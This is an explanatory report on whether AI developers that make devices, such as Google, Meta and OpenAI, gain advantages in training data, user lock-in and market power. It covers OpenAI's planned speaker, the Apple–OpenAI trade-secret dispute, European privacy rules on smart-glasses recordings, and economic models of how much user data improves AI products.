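# AI developers that own devices: training data, user lock-in, market concentration and government leverage

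## AI developers that make devices, and the argument about them

An AI assistant is a service that uses an AI model to answer a user and act for them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Siri are the best known. People usually reach an assistant through a phone, and sometimes through a speaker, a pair of glasses or a car. Some of the companies that train AI models also make these devices and the software that runs them. Google has done so for years. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bought a hardware start-up in 2025 and is developing its first consumer devices. Observers disagree about whether owning both the model and the device gives a company an advantage in data and in keeping users that others cannot match, and about what would follow for markets and for governments that want to regulate AI.

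### The layers of a consumer AI product

A consumer AI product has five layers. The bottom layer is chips and the cloud, the data centres where companies train and run their models. The second is the model, the trained program that turns a request into an answer or a plan of action. (A company that trains models at or near the best available level is a frontier developer.) The third is the assistant, the product built around the model, which stores the conversation and what the user has told it and connects to tools such as a calendar. The fourth is the operating system, the software that runs the device and lets its maker decide what apps may see and do. The top layer is the device, with its microphones, cameras and other sensors.

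Whoever controls a phone's operating system has a say in who receives a spoken request, which assistant answers it, and what that assistant may do. Suppose someone asks their phone to move a dentist's appointment. The operating system passes the recording to whichever assistant the phone uses for spoken requests. The assistant sends the request, along with whatever it has stored about the user, to a model, often in a distant data centre. The model returns a plan to open the calendar, find the appointment and write to the dentist. The assistant can carry out that plan only if the operating system lets it use the calendar and messages. A rival's assistant can run on the same phone, but only as an app, with the access that the phone's maker grants to apps. The maker also picks the default, the service a device uses unless its owner changes the setting.

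Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive layers, to varying degrees. Its defenders point out that a firm with both the assistant and the operating system can design them together without asking anyone for access. Critics focus on the firms that do have to ask. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes the problem in a similar case, where model makers compete with the app developers who build on their models. It argues that competing against one's own customers is not wrong in principle, and that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple all do it. The problem arises when a firm supplies an input that its rivals need and can degrade or withdraw it while keeping full access for itself. The same conflict of interest appears when the input is an operating system instead of a model.

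### Who owns which layers in December 2026

| Company | Model | Assistant | Operating system | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Gemini | Android | Pixel phones, Home speakers |
| Meta | its own | Meta AI | for its own glasses and headsets only | smart glasses, headsets |
| Amazon | its own, alongside others' | Alexa | for its own devices only | Echo speakers |
| Apple | supplied by Google | Siri | iOS and its relatives | iPhone, Mac, Watch |
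| xAI and Tesla | Grok | Grok | Tesla's car software | Tesla cars |
| OpenAI | GPT | ChatGPT | none released | a keypad for programmers; consumer devices in development |
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude | none | none known |

Google is the most complete example of an AI developer that makes devices. It designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains a frontier model and controls Android, which runs phones from Samsung and many other makers as well as Google's own. In June 2026 it released a Home speaker built for Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, reports that critics liked the more natural conversation, but that the speaker tended to ignore some questions and get confused. Google and Amazon have also added AI to their existing speakers.

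Meta owns a model, an assistant and smart glasses. People can use the assistant through the glasses, whose cameras and microphones also collect data. But Meta has no phone operating system, and its glasses rely on a phone that runs Apple's or Google's. Apple, by contrast, makes perhaps the most tightly integrated devices of any company, down to the chips, but licenses its model from Google instead of paying to develop a frontier model. Elon Musk leads both xAI, which trains the Grok models, and Tesla, which puts Grok in its cars.

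Anthropic appears to sell no devices. It has expanded into applications such as Claude Code, a programming tool, which people use on computers and phones made by other firms. This has not held it back with business customers. Brookings cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the $37 billion market for business use of AI models at the end of 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Anthropic had the largest share of the three although it owned the fewest layers. But this is a market for corporate software, where a speaker or a pair of glasses would hardly matter, so we can learn little from it about consumers.

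One reason model developers want to make devices may be that models alone are a poor business. Brookings reports the investor Mary Meeker's view that rival models are converging in capability and that competitors copy each innovation quickly, so models start to look like commodities. The costs are also enormous. OpenAI was on track to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, on annual revenue of around $20 billion. Brookings argues that this pressure pushes developers to look for profit in applications built on top of their models. Extending that argument to devices is an inference, but a natural one.

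### OpenAI's devices

OpenAI itself has disclosed little. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jony Ive, formerly Apple's head of design, announced that OpenAI would acquire io Products, which former Apple executives had founded the year before, for about $6.5 billion. In July, Altman and Ive (2025) wrote in *A letter from Sam & Jony* that the io team had merged with OpenAI, while Ive and his design firm LoveFrom stayed independent and took on design work across the company. Press accounts often say that OpenAI bought Ive's studio, which is not quite accurate. Altman's stated reason for the venture, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, is that today's computers "were designed for a world without AI". In January 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company would unveil its device in the second half of that year. By October OpenAI was telling a court only that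 it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era".

Public information about OpenAI's first device comes from journalists, who mostly cite unnamed people. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report in The Information of a speaker designed to gather information about its user and their surroundings, with a smart lamp also in development and glasses under consideration. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, relayed a fuller account from Bloomberg in July. It described a speaker with a camera, a rechargeable battery and parts that move on their own to make it seem alive, which will use personal information such as emails to learn about its owner. OpenAI staff reportedly call it a computer. Bloomberg's August report, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers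 With First AI Device* (2026), gave a price between $300 and $400 and a release in 2027. An October Bloomberg article, which ran as Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), gave the latest figure of "more than $300". The speaker will not strictly be OpenAI's first hardware, since a small keypad for users of its coding tool Codex reached customers in July 2026.

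A phone is more speculative, and the reports come mainly from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows electronics suppliers. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices*, in April 2026 Kuo described an "AI agent phone" that would replace separate apps with one continuous interface that responds to context. He expects mass production in the first half of 2027, having first said 2028, and shipments of around 30 million phones over 2027 and 2028 if development stays on track. OpenAI has not announced a phone, and Altman and Ive had earlier said that they did not want to make a device with a screen. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI eventually wants to offer something that could replace the smartphone, though this need not be a phone.

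Kuo's argument for making a phone has become a standard part of the case for device ownership. He argues that the smartphone is the only device that captures a user's full real-time state (location, activity, communication and context). He also argues that only a company that controls both the operating system and the hardware can offer a comprehensive agent service, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks across everything a person does.

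The data claim is plausible when a phone is compared with a speaker, which stays in the house. It is weaker when a phone is compared with glasses, because a phone in a pocket doesn't record what its owner is looking at. The control claim goes further than the evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots without owning an operating system. These always-on agents work through a web browser on a computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots may well be clumsier than an agent with full control of a phone, but that would make ownership an advantage, not the necessity Kuo says it is. His forecast of 30 million shipments over two years would be less than 1.5% of smartphone sales in that period, since the industry sells well over a billion a year.

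AI companies have failed at hardware before. Humane, a start-up, released a wearable AI pin in 2024 as an alternative to the smartphone. Critics said it was slow and overheated, and HP then bought the company for $116 million and shut the product down.

### Apple's lawsuit

OpenAI's other obstacle is a lawsuit that Apple filed on 10 July 2026 in federal court in California against OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees. The employees are Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple, co-founded io and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January.

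Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) alleges that Liu kept a work laptop, used a login bug to get into Apple's network storage after he had left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. It also alleges that Tan told job candidates still working at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews, and that OpenAI got an Apple supplier to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by letting it believe that Apple had agreed. Apple also says that more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. OpenAI denies the allegations. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but that using documents they took with them would be a problem for OpenAI.

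Apple asked in August for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI until trial. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one, though he called Apple's request to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". Two days later he approved an agreement between the parties that made the injunction request moot. *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that the defendants promised to preserve evidence, to hand over forensic copies of devices and accounts that hold Apple material for Apple's expert to inspect, and not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information. The agreement left open whether anyone took a trade secret. *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Davila has since set the trial for 19 July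 2027.

OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), it accuses Apple of gaining confidential plans from an employee who spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple, and of discouraging hardware suppliers from working on OpenAI's devices. It also says that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then makes it hard to separate the two when they leave. OpenAI argues that this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple denies using the returned employee's knowledge or trying to suppress competition in AI devices.

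The claim about suppliers, if true, is the part of the case most relevant to the wider question. Apple says OpenAI has turned to Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek, all of which already work for Apple. An established device maker might therefore slow a newcomer through shared suppliers, long before customers choose between their products. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg argues that the lawsuit is already slowing OpenAI somewhat by making suppliers wary and deterring Apple engineers from interviewing there. The two companies remain partners, however. ChatGPT has been part of Apple's software for two years, and Apple says in its complaint that this agreement is not at issue.

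### The argument in four premises

The case that device ownership gives an AI developer a decisive advantage rests on four premises.

1. Devices collect data that rivals cannot get.
2. Such data makes AI models markedly better.
3. Device owners keep their users. In the strong form of this claim the users are locked in: they stay with a provider although they would choose a rival if they were starting afresh.
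4. Device owners can and will shut out rivals. Economists call this foreclosure: denying or degrading rivals' access to an input or to customers, so that they compete less effectively.

People who accept the premises draw two conclusions. The first is that a few firms will hold most of the market for assistants, and perhaps for models too. The second is that power will shift between AI firms and governments, changing governance leverage, which is how far a public authority can make the firms comply in practice and how far the firms can resist.

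Each of these premises is disputed, and any one could be false even if the others are true. The premise about exclusive data, for example, is only partly right. A camera in the living room records things that no laptop app could, but any assistant can read the emails that OpenAI's speaker will reportedly read, if the user grants it access. Rivals are therefore shut out of only some of the data that makes the device personal. Exclusive data may also not be useful. If footage of kitchens adds little to a model that has already learned from most of the public internet, exclusive access to that footage is of little value to the developer.

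User lock-in would hurt OpenAI before it helped, because if phone owners hardly ever switch, Apple and Google are safe and an OpenAI phone will struggle to find buyers. OpenAI's bet makes sense only if a good enough assistant can draw people away from the devices they have, and in that case a still better assistant could later draw them away from OpenAI.

Whether a company can shut out rivals and whether it will are separate questions. AI firms have been willing to do it where they control an input. Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf from its models in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it, and later cut off OpenAI itself. Brookings, which recounts both episodes, says that such refusals do serious damage only when the rival has no alternative, and that app developers could still use other models that were about as good. Someone who builds an assistant for phones has fewer alternatives,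 because nearly all phones run either Apple's system or Google's. Yet Apple let ChatGPT into its system.

The conclusions could follow even if some of the premises are false. The market could become concentrated through data, if exclusive recordings make one firm's model better than anyone else's. It could also become concentrated through distribution, if device makers keep their users and exclude rival assistants, even if the data were worthless. Concentration could also happen without devices. Menlo Ventures estimated that three firms, including Anthropic, already held almost 90% of the business market for models.

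The conclusion about governments is even less well supported, because it is unclear whether making devices would give a developer more or less power over them. Officials can inspect a device maker's factories and suppliers and stop its shipments at a border, so in that respect it is easier to pressure than a firm that only offers a website. But a firm is also harder to punish when many millions of voters rely on its devices every day.

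## What device sensors record, and what may be used for training

When people say that devices give AI developers data that rivals cannot get, they may mean that the data is plentiful compared with what developers already have, useful for making a model better at something, or exclusive, meaning that rivals can get neither it nor a good substitute. Data from a device could have one of these qualities without the others.

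### From the microphone to the training set

Much of what a device senses never reaches its maker. A microphone picks up anyone within earshot, a camera captures whatever is in front of it, and a phone works out its location from satellites, Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. Location tracking can run in the background all day, while cameras usually run only on request. The microphone in a smart speaker or a pair of smart glasses is always on, but a small program on the device checks the sound for a wake phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Meta", and discards everything else.

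After the wake phrase the device records the request and, in most products, sends it to the company's servers, because the device is too weak to run a large model. The company answers and then stores some of the exchange, such as a transcript, the audio or an image, for as long as its terms permit. Later it may choose some of the stored material for training, often after paid workers have checked or labelled it. If the device handles a request by itself, the company has nothing to store. (Some companies use federated learning, in which each device works out a small update to a shared model and sends only the update, but this has mostly served small models such as the one behind a phone keyboard.)

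A device that sensed continuously would collect far more. heise online's *AI Devices* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI wants its eventual device to be always on, so that it has enough context to be a useful companion and might, for example, remember something its owner heard earlier in the day. According to the article, OpenAI will probably put great weight on processing the data locally, since people would not accept a device that sent everything to the cloud, although the first, simpler products will rely on the cloud. The more a device records, the more its owner will want the recordings to stay on it, and the company cannot train on recordings it doesn't receive.

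### Meta's glasses

Meta's smart glasses are the best test of the premise so far, because people wear them in public and for hours at a time. Meta makes them with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, mostly under the Ray-Ban brand. The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and that Meta shipped 3.4 million of them (EconoTimes, *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds*, 2026).

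Growth in smart glasses may have slowed since. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which also include glasses with built-in hearing aids, rose 20% to €486 million in the third quarter. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* mentions signs of slowing growth in smart glasses.

The most detailed public account of what Ray-Ban Meta glasses record comes from Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervises Meta in Germany. Its staff took apart a first-generation pair, monitored the traffic of the companion phone app, and asked Meta for the data it held on their use. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) describes the authority's 53-page report, published in September.

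The glasses have a 12-megapixel camera and five microphones. The investigators found that the wake phrase started a recording almost only when the wearer spoke it. False starts were rare and came from similar words, such as "metamorphosis", and the system could generally detect the error and stop. The glasses do not seem to record everything around them, but the investigators could not fully check this because Meta encrypts most of the traffic between the app and its servers, and because they could not read the memory chip inside the frame.

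Much of what Meta's app keeps is visible, including the time of every voice command and the text of every reply. When wearers delete their chats, the same requests remain in a separate voice log, which they have to find in another menu. If they withdraw consent to voice storage, Meta stops saving new recordings but keeps the old ones.

The investigators also found empty database tables with names such as "face_group", but no sign that the glasses were identifying anyone. In June, though, the magazine WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had reported software that could recognise people the wearer had met before. Meta changed the software later that month to prevent this. The episode shows an advantage of owning a device, because its maker can start collecting a new kind of data from millions of people with a software update.

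Meta trains on some of this material by default. Since May 2025 it has used Europeans' conversations with its assistant for training unless they object, and the Hamburg investigators found that it calls the result "Flywheel data". Meta's documentation for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, lists people's interactions with Meta AI among the training data. Meta has said that it does not train on the photos and videos wearers take unless they share them with Meta AI or publish them. For example, a photo of a menu stays private, but if the wearer asks the assistant to translate the menu, Meta receives the photo and may train on it.

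People may also see what the devices record. In late February 2026 Swedish journalists reported that staff at a Meta subcontractor in Kenya had been reviewing clips from customers' glasses. Nag's *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale* (2026), in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen, described footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and said the purpose of the work was to develop AI tools. American customers sued. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) reports that in August the plaintiffs in one case extended it to bystanders, alleging that video from the glasses had gone to Sama, a contractor in Nairobi. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes similar claims by other users. The courts have not yet decided these cases.

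The reports also suggest that the data is useful. Raw footage is much more useful for training a model once someone has described what it shows, and a company is unlikely to pay people to describe footage it thinks is worthless. But labelling each clip costs money, so Meta probably uses only a small part of what it receives.

### Meta's terms beside Amazon's and OpenAI's

Amazon's Alexa is the best-known assistant for smart speakers. ChatGPT has no device of its own and reaches most users through an app or website, so it serves as a comparison.

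| | Meta's glasses | Amazon's Alexa | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | wake phrase, button or touch | wake word or button | user types, speaks or uploads a file |
| What the company receives | requests to Meta AI, with any image attached | spoken requests | the whole conversation and any files |
| How long it keeps this | voice recordings for up to a year by default | until the owner deletes them, unless the owner chooses not to save them | until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days |
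| Training | yes, unless a European user objects | yes, to improve speech recognition and language understanding | yes for personal accounts, unless the user switches it off |

Amazon has moved towards collecting more audio. Until March 2025, owners of some Echo speakers in the United States could have the device turn their speech into text and send only the text. Amazon then withdrew the option, saying its new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. In 2023, it had agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it kept children's voice recordings for years and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them.

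OpenAI trains on chats from personal accounts by default, but it trains on audio from voice conversations only if the user chooses to share it. It doesn't train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in.

Meta, Amazon and OpenAI all train by default on what people tell their assistants. Meta and Amazon get no broader permission by making the device than OpenAI gets with an app, but they get different material, such as a picture of what the person was looking at or a spoken request that the person would not have bothered to type.

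### How much text could ten million wearers produce?

The following estimate, which is the author's own arithmetic, assumes that ten million people wear future glasses that record everything they say. At the rate Meta shipped glasses in early 2026, selling that many would take about eighteen months.

Mehl and colleagues (2007), in *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?*, fitted 396 students with recorders that switched on at intervals, and estimated that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about three quarters of an English word, or roughly 1.3 tokens a word. This gives

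10,000,000 wearers × 16,000 words × 1.3 tokens × 365 days ≈ 76 trillion tokens a year.

That is a great deal of text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout, a year later, on about 40 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Ten million talkative wearers would match the central estimate in four years. (A larger study in 2025 found that people spoke nearer 13,000 words a day, which lowers the annual total to 62 trillion.)

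However, almost none of this would reach a training set, because today's glasses record only requests. If each wearer made twenty fifteen-word requests a day, the total would be 1.4 trillion tokens a year, less than a tenth of what Llama 3 was trained on.

Continuous recording would run into other limits. Some wearers would refuse. A survey that PPC Land cites found that only 7% of Meta's German users wanted the company to train AI on their data, though far more than 7% will leave a default setting alone, so suppose that half take part. Batteries are another problem. Meta advertises about eight hours of ordinary use for its second-generation glasses, and constant recording would drain them much faster, so suppose that they catch a quarter of what people say. Finally, everyday speech is repetitive and often says little. Developers already throw away much of the text that they collect from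 the web, and they would surely throw away most of "have you seen my keys?" If they kept a fifth, the total would be

76 trillion × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5 ≈ 1.9 trillion tokens a year.

These fractions are guesses, and more optimistic assumptions could support a figure several times higher. But a company with no device could match even that. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If the average message had thirty words, which is also a guess, users were writing at a rate of about 37 trillion tokens a year through an app and a website.

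Google also has a large source of speech in YouTube. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) reports that people upload more than 500 hours of video to it every minute. With continuous talking at 150 words a minute, a year's uploads would contain about 3 trillion tokens. Much of the video is music or silence, but the amount is still comparable to the speech that would be left from the ten million pairs of glasses.

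Speech from glasses could be more useful per token than these totals suggest. People say many things that they never write down, often in dialects and small languages that are scarce on the web. A developer who wanted an assistant to understand a Bavarian farmer or the conversation at a noisy family dinner would value such recordings, even if they were a small part of its data. How much additional user data improves a model overall is contested.

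### Bystanders

The calculation counts only the wearer's words. Recording the other side of each conversation might double the total, but the other speaker has not agreed to this. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including their face or voice, and a company needs a legal basis to process it. The two realistic bases for AI training are consent and legitimate interest. Consent requires that people know what will happen to the recording and agree before it starts. Legitimate interest does not require agreement, but the company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people affected do not outweigh it.

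Consent is hard to get because bystanders seldom know that they are on camera. A white light on the frame is meant to alert them, but the Hamburg authority found that it was close to invisible outdoors, and that on second-generation glasses it does not come on when the wearer asks Meta AI about the surroundings. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, notes that the authority did not make clear from what distances and angles it had tested the light. However, a survey by HateAid, a German campaign group, supports the authority's conclusion. In the survey, 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, as Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*.

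The authority thought that Meta could not generally rely on legitimate interest either, since bystanders have no relationship with the company, cannot object beforehand, and cannot easily have their data removed from a trained model. This seemed to conflict with a May 2025 ruling in which the Cologne Higher Regional Court let Meta train on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of registered adults. The Hamburg authority replied that those users had chosen to publish, and that Meta had told them about the training and let them opt out. The distinction seems sound, since someone walking past a person wearing the glasses has made no such choice and gets neither notice nor a way to opt out.

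The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes a similar position. In *115th Plenary meeting*, it repeats its general view that legitimate interest can sometimes justify developing an AI model. But Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that the board, in its October 2026 statement, calls that basis "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training on bystanders' images.

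The regulators seem to differ on whether the GDPR applies to people who wear smart glasses. The EDPB says in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that it does not apply to wearers who use the glasses for purely personal purposes, such as private translation, although it still applies to the manufacturer. The Hamburg authority argues that a wearer who leaves AI training switched on is no longer acting privately, because the recording goes into a company's product, and that the wearer and Meta are then jointly responsible. On that reading, many European wearers are probably breaking the law by leaving a default setting unchanged. No regulator will pursue them one by one, so the practical target would be Meta's default.

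So far these findings do not bind Meta, because the EDPB's statement is guidance and the Hamburg report is not an order. A court in Amsterdam may issue a binding decision. On 26 November, Dutch groups asked it to halt sales of the glasses and to stop Meta training on recordings of people in the Netherlands, and Soares reports that a ruling is due by 24 December. The Dutch privacy regulator has advised consumers not to buy camera glasses for general use for now, and Norway's government plans a temporary ban in places such as beaches, schools and museums. Nicolaus reported in September that Germany's Federal Network Agency, which enforces a ban on disguised recording devices, saw no grounds for banning the glasses.

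EU lawmakers may loosen the rules before regulators enforce them. In October the Council, which represents the member states, backed amendments to the GDPR that name legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training. It also rejected the European Commission's proposal to give people an unconditional right to object. People would have to justify an objection, and in some circumstances the company could continue anyway. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would let companies train "without obstacles".

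That may overstate it for bystanders, if companies still have to weigh their interest against other people's rights. The amendments would probably help Meta more with wearers, who, unlike bystanders, have an account and a settings menu. Meta could also remove other people from the data before training, and the Hamburg investigators found that it already masks faces in some images. Removing everyone else's voice from a conversation would make the recording easier to defend, but much less informative.

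### Can rivals get the same data?

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate and a right to have it passed to a third party of their choice. A connected product is roughly any item that collects data about its use or surroundings and can transmit it, so a speaker, a car or a pair of smart glasses should qualify. Users pay nothing, but the company holding the data may charge the third party reasonable compensation. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also let users access the data directly, where this is feasible.

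In principle, a million wearers could tell Meta to send their data to a start-up with a rival assistant, but the Act leaves out most of what the start-up would want for training. Its preamble excludes content, including the audio and video that users record with a device, and insights that the company derives from the data with its own algorithms. It covers voice assistants only where they interact with a connected product, so it includes a command to dim the lights but not a question about Portuguese history. The start-up would receive mainly logs and sensor readings, such as when the wearer used the glasses and how they moved.

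Nobody may use data obtained under the EU's Data Act to develop a competing connected product, so a maker of rival glasses could not use it to design them. Gatekeepers, the large platforms designated under the Digital Markets Act, cannot receive data under the Data Act, which rules out Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Companies can also refuse to share data in exceptional cases, if disclosing trade secrets would probably cause them serious economic damage. In November 2025 the Commission proposed also letting companies refuse when trade secrets might leak to countries with weak protection for them. If the data concerns other people, the GDPR applies to the transfer.

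The GDPR has its own right to portability, which lets people take a copy of data they gave a company. This might cover their recorded requests. But one person's requests are of little use for training, so a rival would have to persuade a great many people to make the effort of transferring theirs.

European law therefore leaves Meta's recordings largely exclusive to Meta. How much this matters depends on whether rivals can get similar data elsewhere. Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that rivals often cannot get the data that big firms collect from their users, because it is generated inside closed systems and the firms restrict access by contract. She points out that Google trains its models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms. She also cites other scholars who reply that much proprietary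 data is neither unique nor irreplaceable.

The reply is convincing for text and ordinary questions. A ChatGPT user can photograph the same menu with a phone and ask for the same translation, and OpenAI then has much the same picture and question that Meta would have. The reply is less convincing for context, such as where the person was, what they had been looking at for the past ten minutes, and what they did with the answer. An app can collect this only while it is open, and only with the access that the phone's maker allows, which has become a matter for EU regulators on Android. Glasses can also supply hours of video from the wearer's point of view, which robot makers want and which is scarce elsewhere. If device makers have data that rivals cannot replace, it is more likely to be this context and video than the words people speak.

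## Whether more user data makes a better model

Context and video that only a device maker can collect give it an advantage only if they improve its products. Companies use user data to improve products in two ways. In across-user learning, a company pools data from all its users to improve the product for everyone. For example, Google Maps uses data from drivers' phones to estimate traffic speeds and update the forecast for every driver. In within-user learning, a company uses one person's data to improve the product for that person. For example, a smart thermostat learns when its owner gets up, but this doesn't improve the thermostat for other users.

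AI assistants learn in both ways. If OpenAI trains its next model on people's conversations, everyone gets the improvement. ChatGPT can also remember that a user is allergic to nuts, which helps only that user and doesn't change the model. So the premise that device data makes AI models markedly better is about across-user learning.

### Why data differs from a network effect

Commentators often describe user data as a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each person as other people join, as with a telephone network or a messaging app. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the economics consultancy Oxera, where Wright is an associate, argue that data usually protects a company less than a network effect does. A rival can buy data or write a better algorithm, but it can't buy the friends a new customer wants to reach. Extra data also tends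 to lose its value fairly early, while each new member of a messaging app is still another person to talk to.

Expectations about what other people will use matter less too. Someone choosing a map app can compare the maps, but someone choosing a messaging app has to guess where their friends will be next year, and the safest guess is the app they all use now. Data also improves a product only if engineers keep cleaning it and training on it, whereas buyers and sellers on Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, would keep attracting each other even if the company stopped improving the site.

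Data can still give a developer a lasting advantage when rare cases matter. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of Mobileye, which makes collision warnings for cars. Such a system might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data and need far more to reach 99.99%, but lives depend on that improvement. An assistant that books flights may be similar. If it gets one booking in twenty wrong, few people will trust it with a credit card, so the data that removes the last errors could be worth more than all the data before it.

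### How a company with less data can win

The value of a lead in user data depends on the shape of the learning curve, which shows how much a product improves as its maker gets more data. In a hypothetical example, data from N million users adds 10(1 − e^(−N/10)) points to a product's quality. This curve levels off, whereas a logarithmic curve such as 5 log₁₀ N keeps rising without limit.

| Users whose data the company has | Gain if the curve levels off | Gain if the curve is logarithmic |
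|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 million | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100 million | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 billion | 10.0 | 15.0 |

If the curve levels off, an entrant with 30 million users is only half a point behind an incumbent with 100 million, and growing to a billion users brings no further gain. If the curve is logarithmic, having ten times as many users as a competitor always gives a five-point advantage, whether the lead is 100 million to 10 million or a billion to 100 million.

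Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, put learning curves into a model of competition. In the 2020 working version of that paper, an incumbent I and an entrant E compete for the same customers in every period, and whichever firm wins them learns from them. Each product has a basic value s, which has nothing to do with data, plus a gain f(N) from the N customers the firm has served so far. The entrant wins if its basic product is better by at least Δ:

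s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^t [f_I(N_I + t) − f_E(N_E + t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

N is the number of periods' worth of customers, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period relative to this one. Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's current and future leads in learning. It compares how good the incumbent's product would become if the incumbent won every customer from now on with how good the entrant's would become if the entrant won them all.

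Suppose a period is a year, the winner learns from 10 million customers a year, and δ is 0.9. An entrant with data on 10 million users faces an incumbent with data on 100 million. If the curve levels off, today's gap is 3.7 points and Δ is 0.55. If the curve is logarithmic, today's gap is 5 points and Δ is about 2.1. Δ is smaller than the gap in both cases because the entrant can sell below cost at first, collect data, and earn the money back later with a better product. An entrant whose basic product is one point better would win if the curve levels off and lose if it is logarithmic.

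But this works only if the entrant can pay people to switch, and many assistants are already free. In Hagiu and Wright's analysis of prices stuck at zero, customers choose whichever product is better today, so the entrant has to make up the whole gap of 3.7 or 5 points. Developers can attract users in other ways, such as giving away more use of their best model, so the hurdle for a new assistant is probably somewhere between these two cases. A lead in user data may therefore protect a free product better than a paid one.

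If learning is entirely within-user, the condition for the entrant to win is the same, but the winner makes less profit. Customers foresee that the product will become harder to leave as it learns from their data, so they demand a better deal at the start.

The result changes when a product learns both from each user and across all its users, as assistants do. Someone who will spend months teaching an assistant their habits wants the one that most other people will choose, because it will improve fastest. If everybody expects everybody else to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay even though they would be better off moving together. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this, although anyone can switch to Bing for free.

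### Evidence from search engines

Search engines offer the best evidence on the shape of a real learning curve, because they have recorded for decades what people type and which results they click. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues analysed logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had not recorded in the previous year, followed each for the next year, and measured quality by how often people clicked the top result.

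People's interest in a subject also changes with time. The first people to search for a news story may click eagerly, while later ones may only want to check a date. The economists therefore counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different result at the top. They found that as a term went from one search to 5,000, the share of people clicking on the top result rose by about six percentage points. The rise was close to logarithmic, with each doubling in searches adding roughly as much as the one before.

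A leader keeps its advantage on a logarithmic curve, but this curve rises slowly. In the paper's model, Google has about 89% of American desktop searches and Bing has the rest, so their combined data would be about nine times Bing's. Allcott and colleagues estimated that with Google's data, the share of Bing users who click on the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their simulation, Google's market share did not change and the average user gained about one cent a year, partly because people in their field experiment barely reacted to better or worse results.

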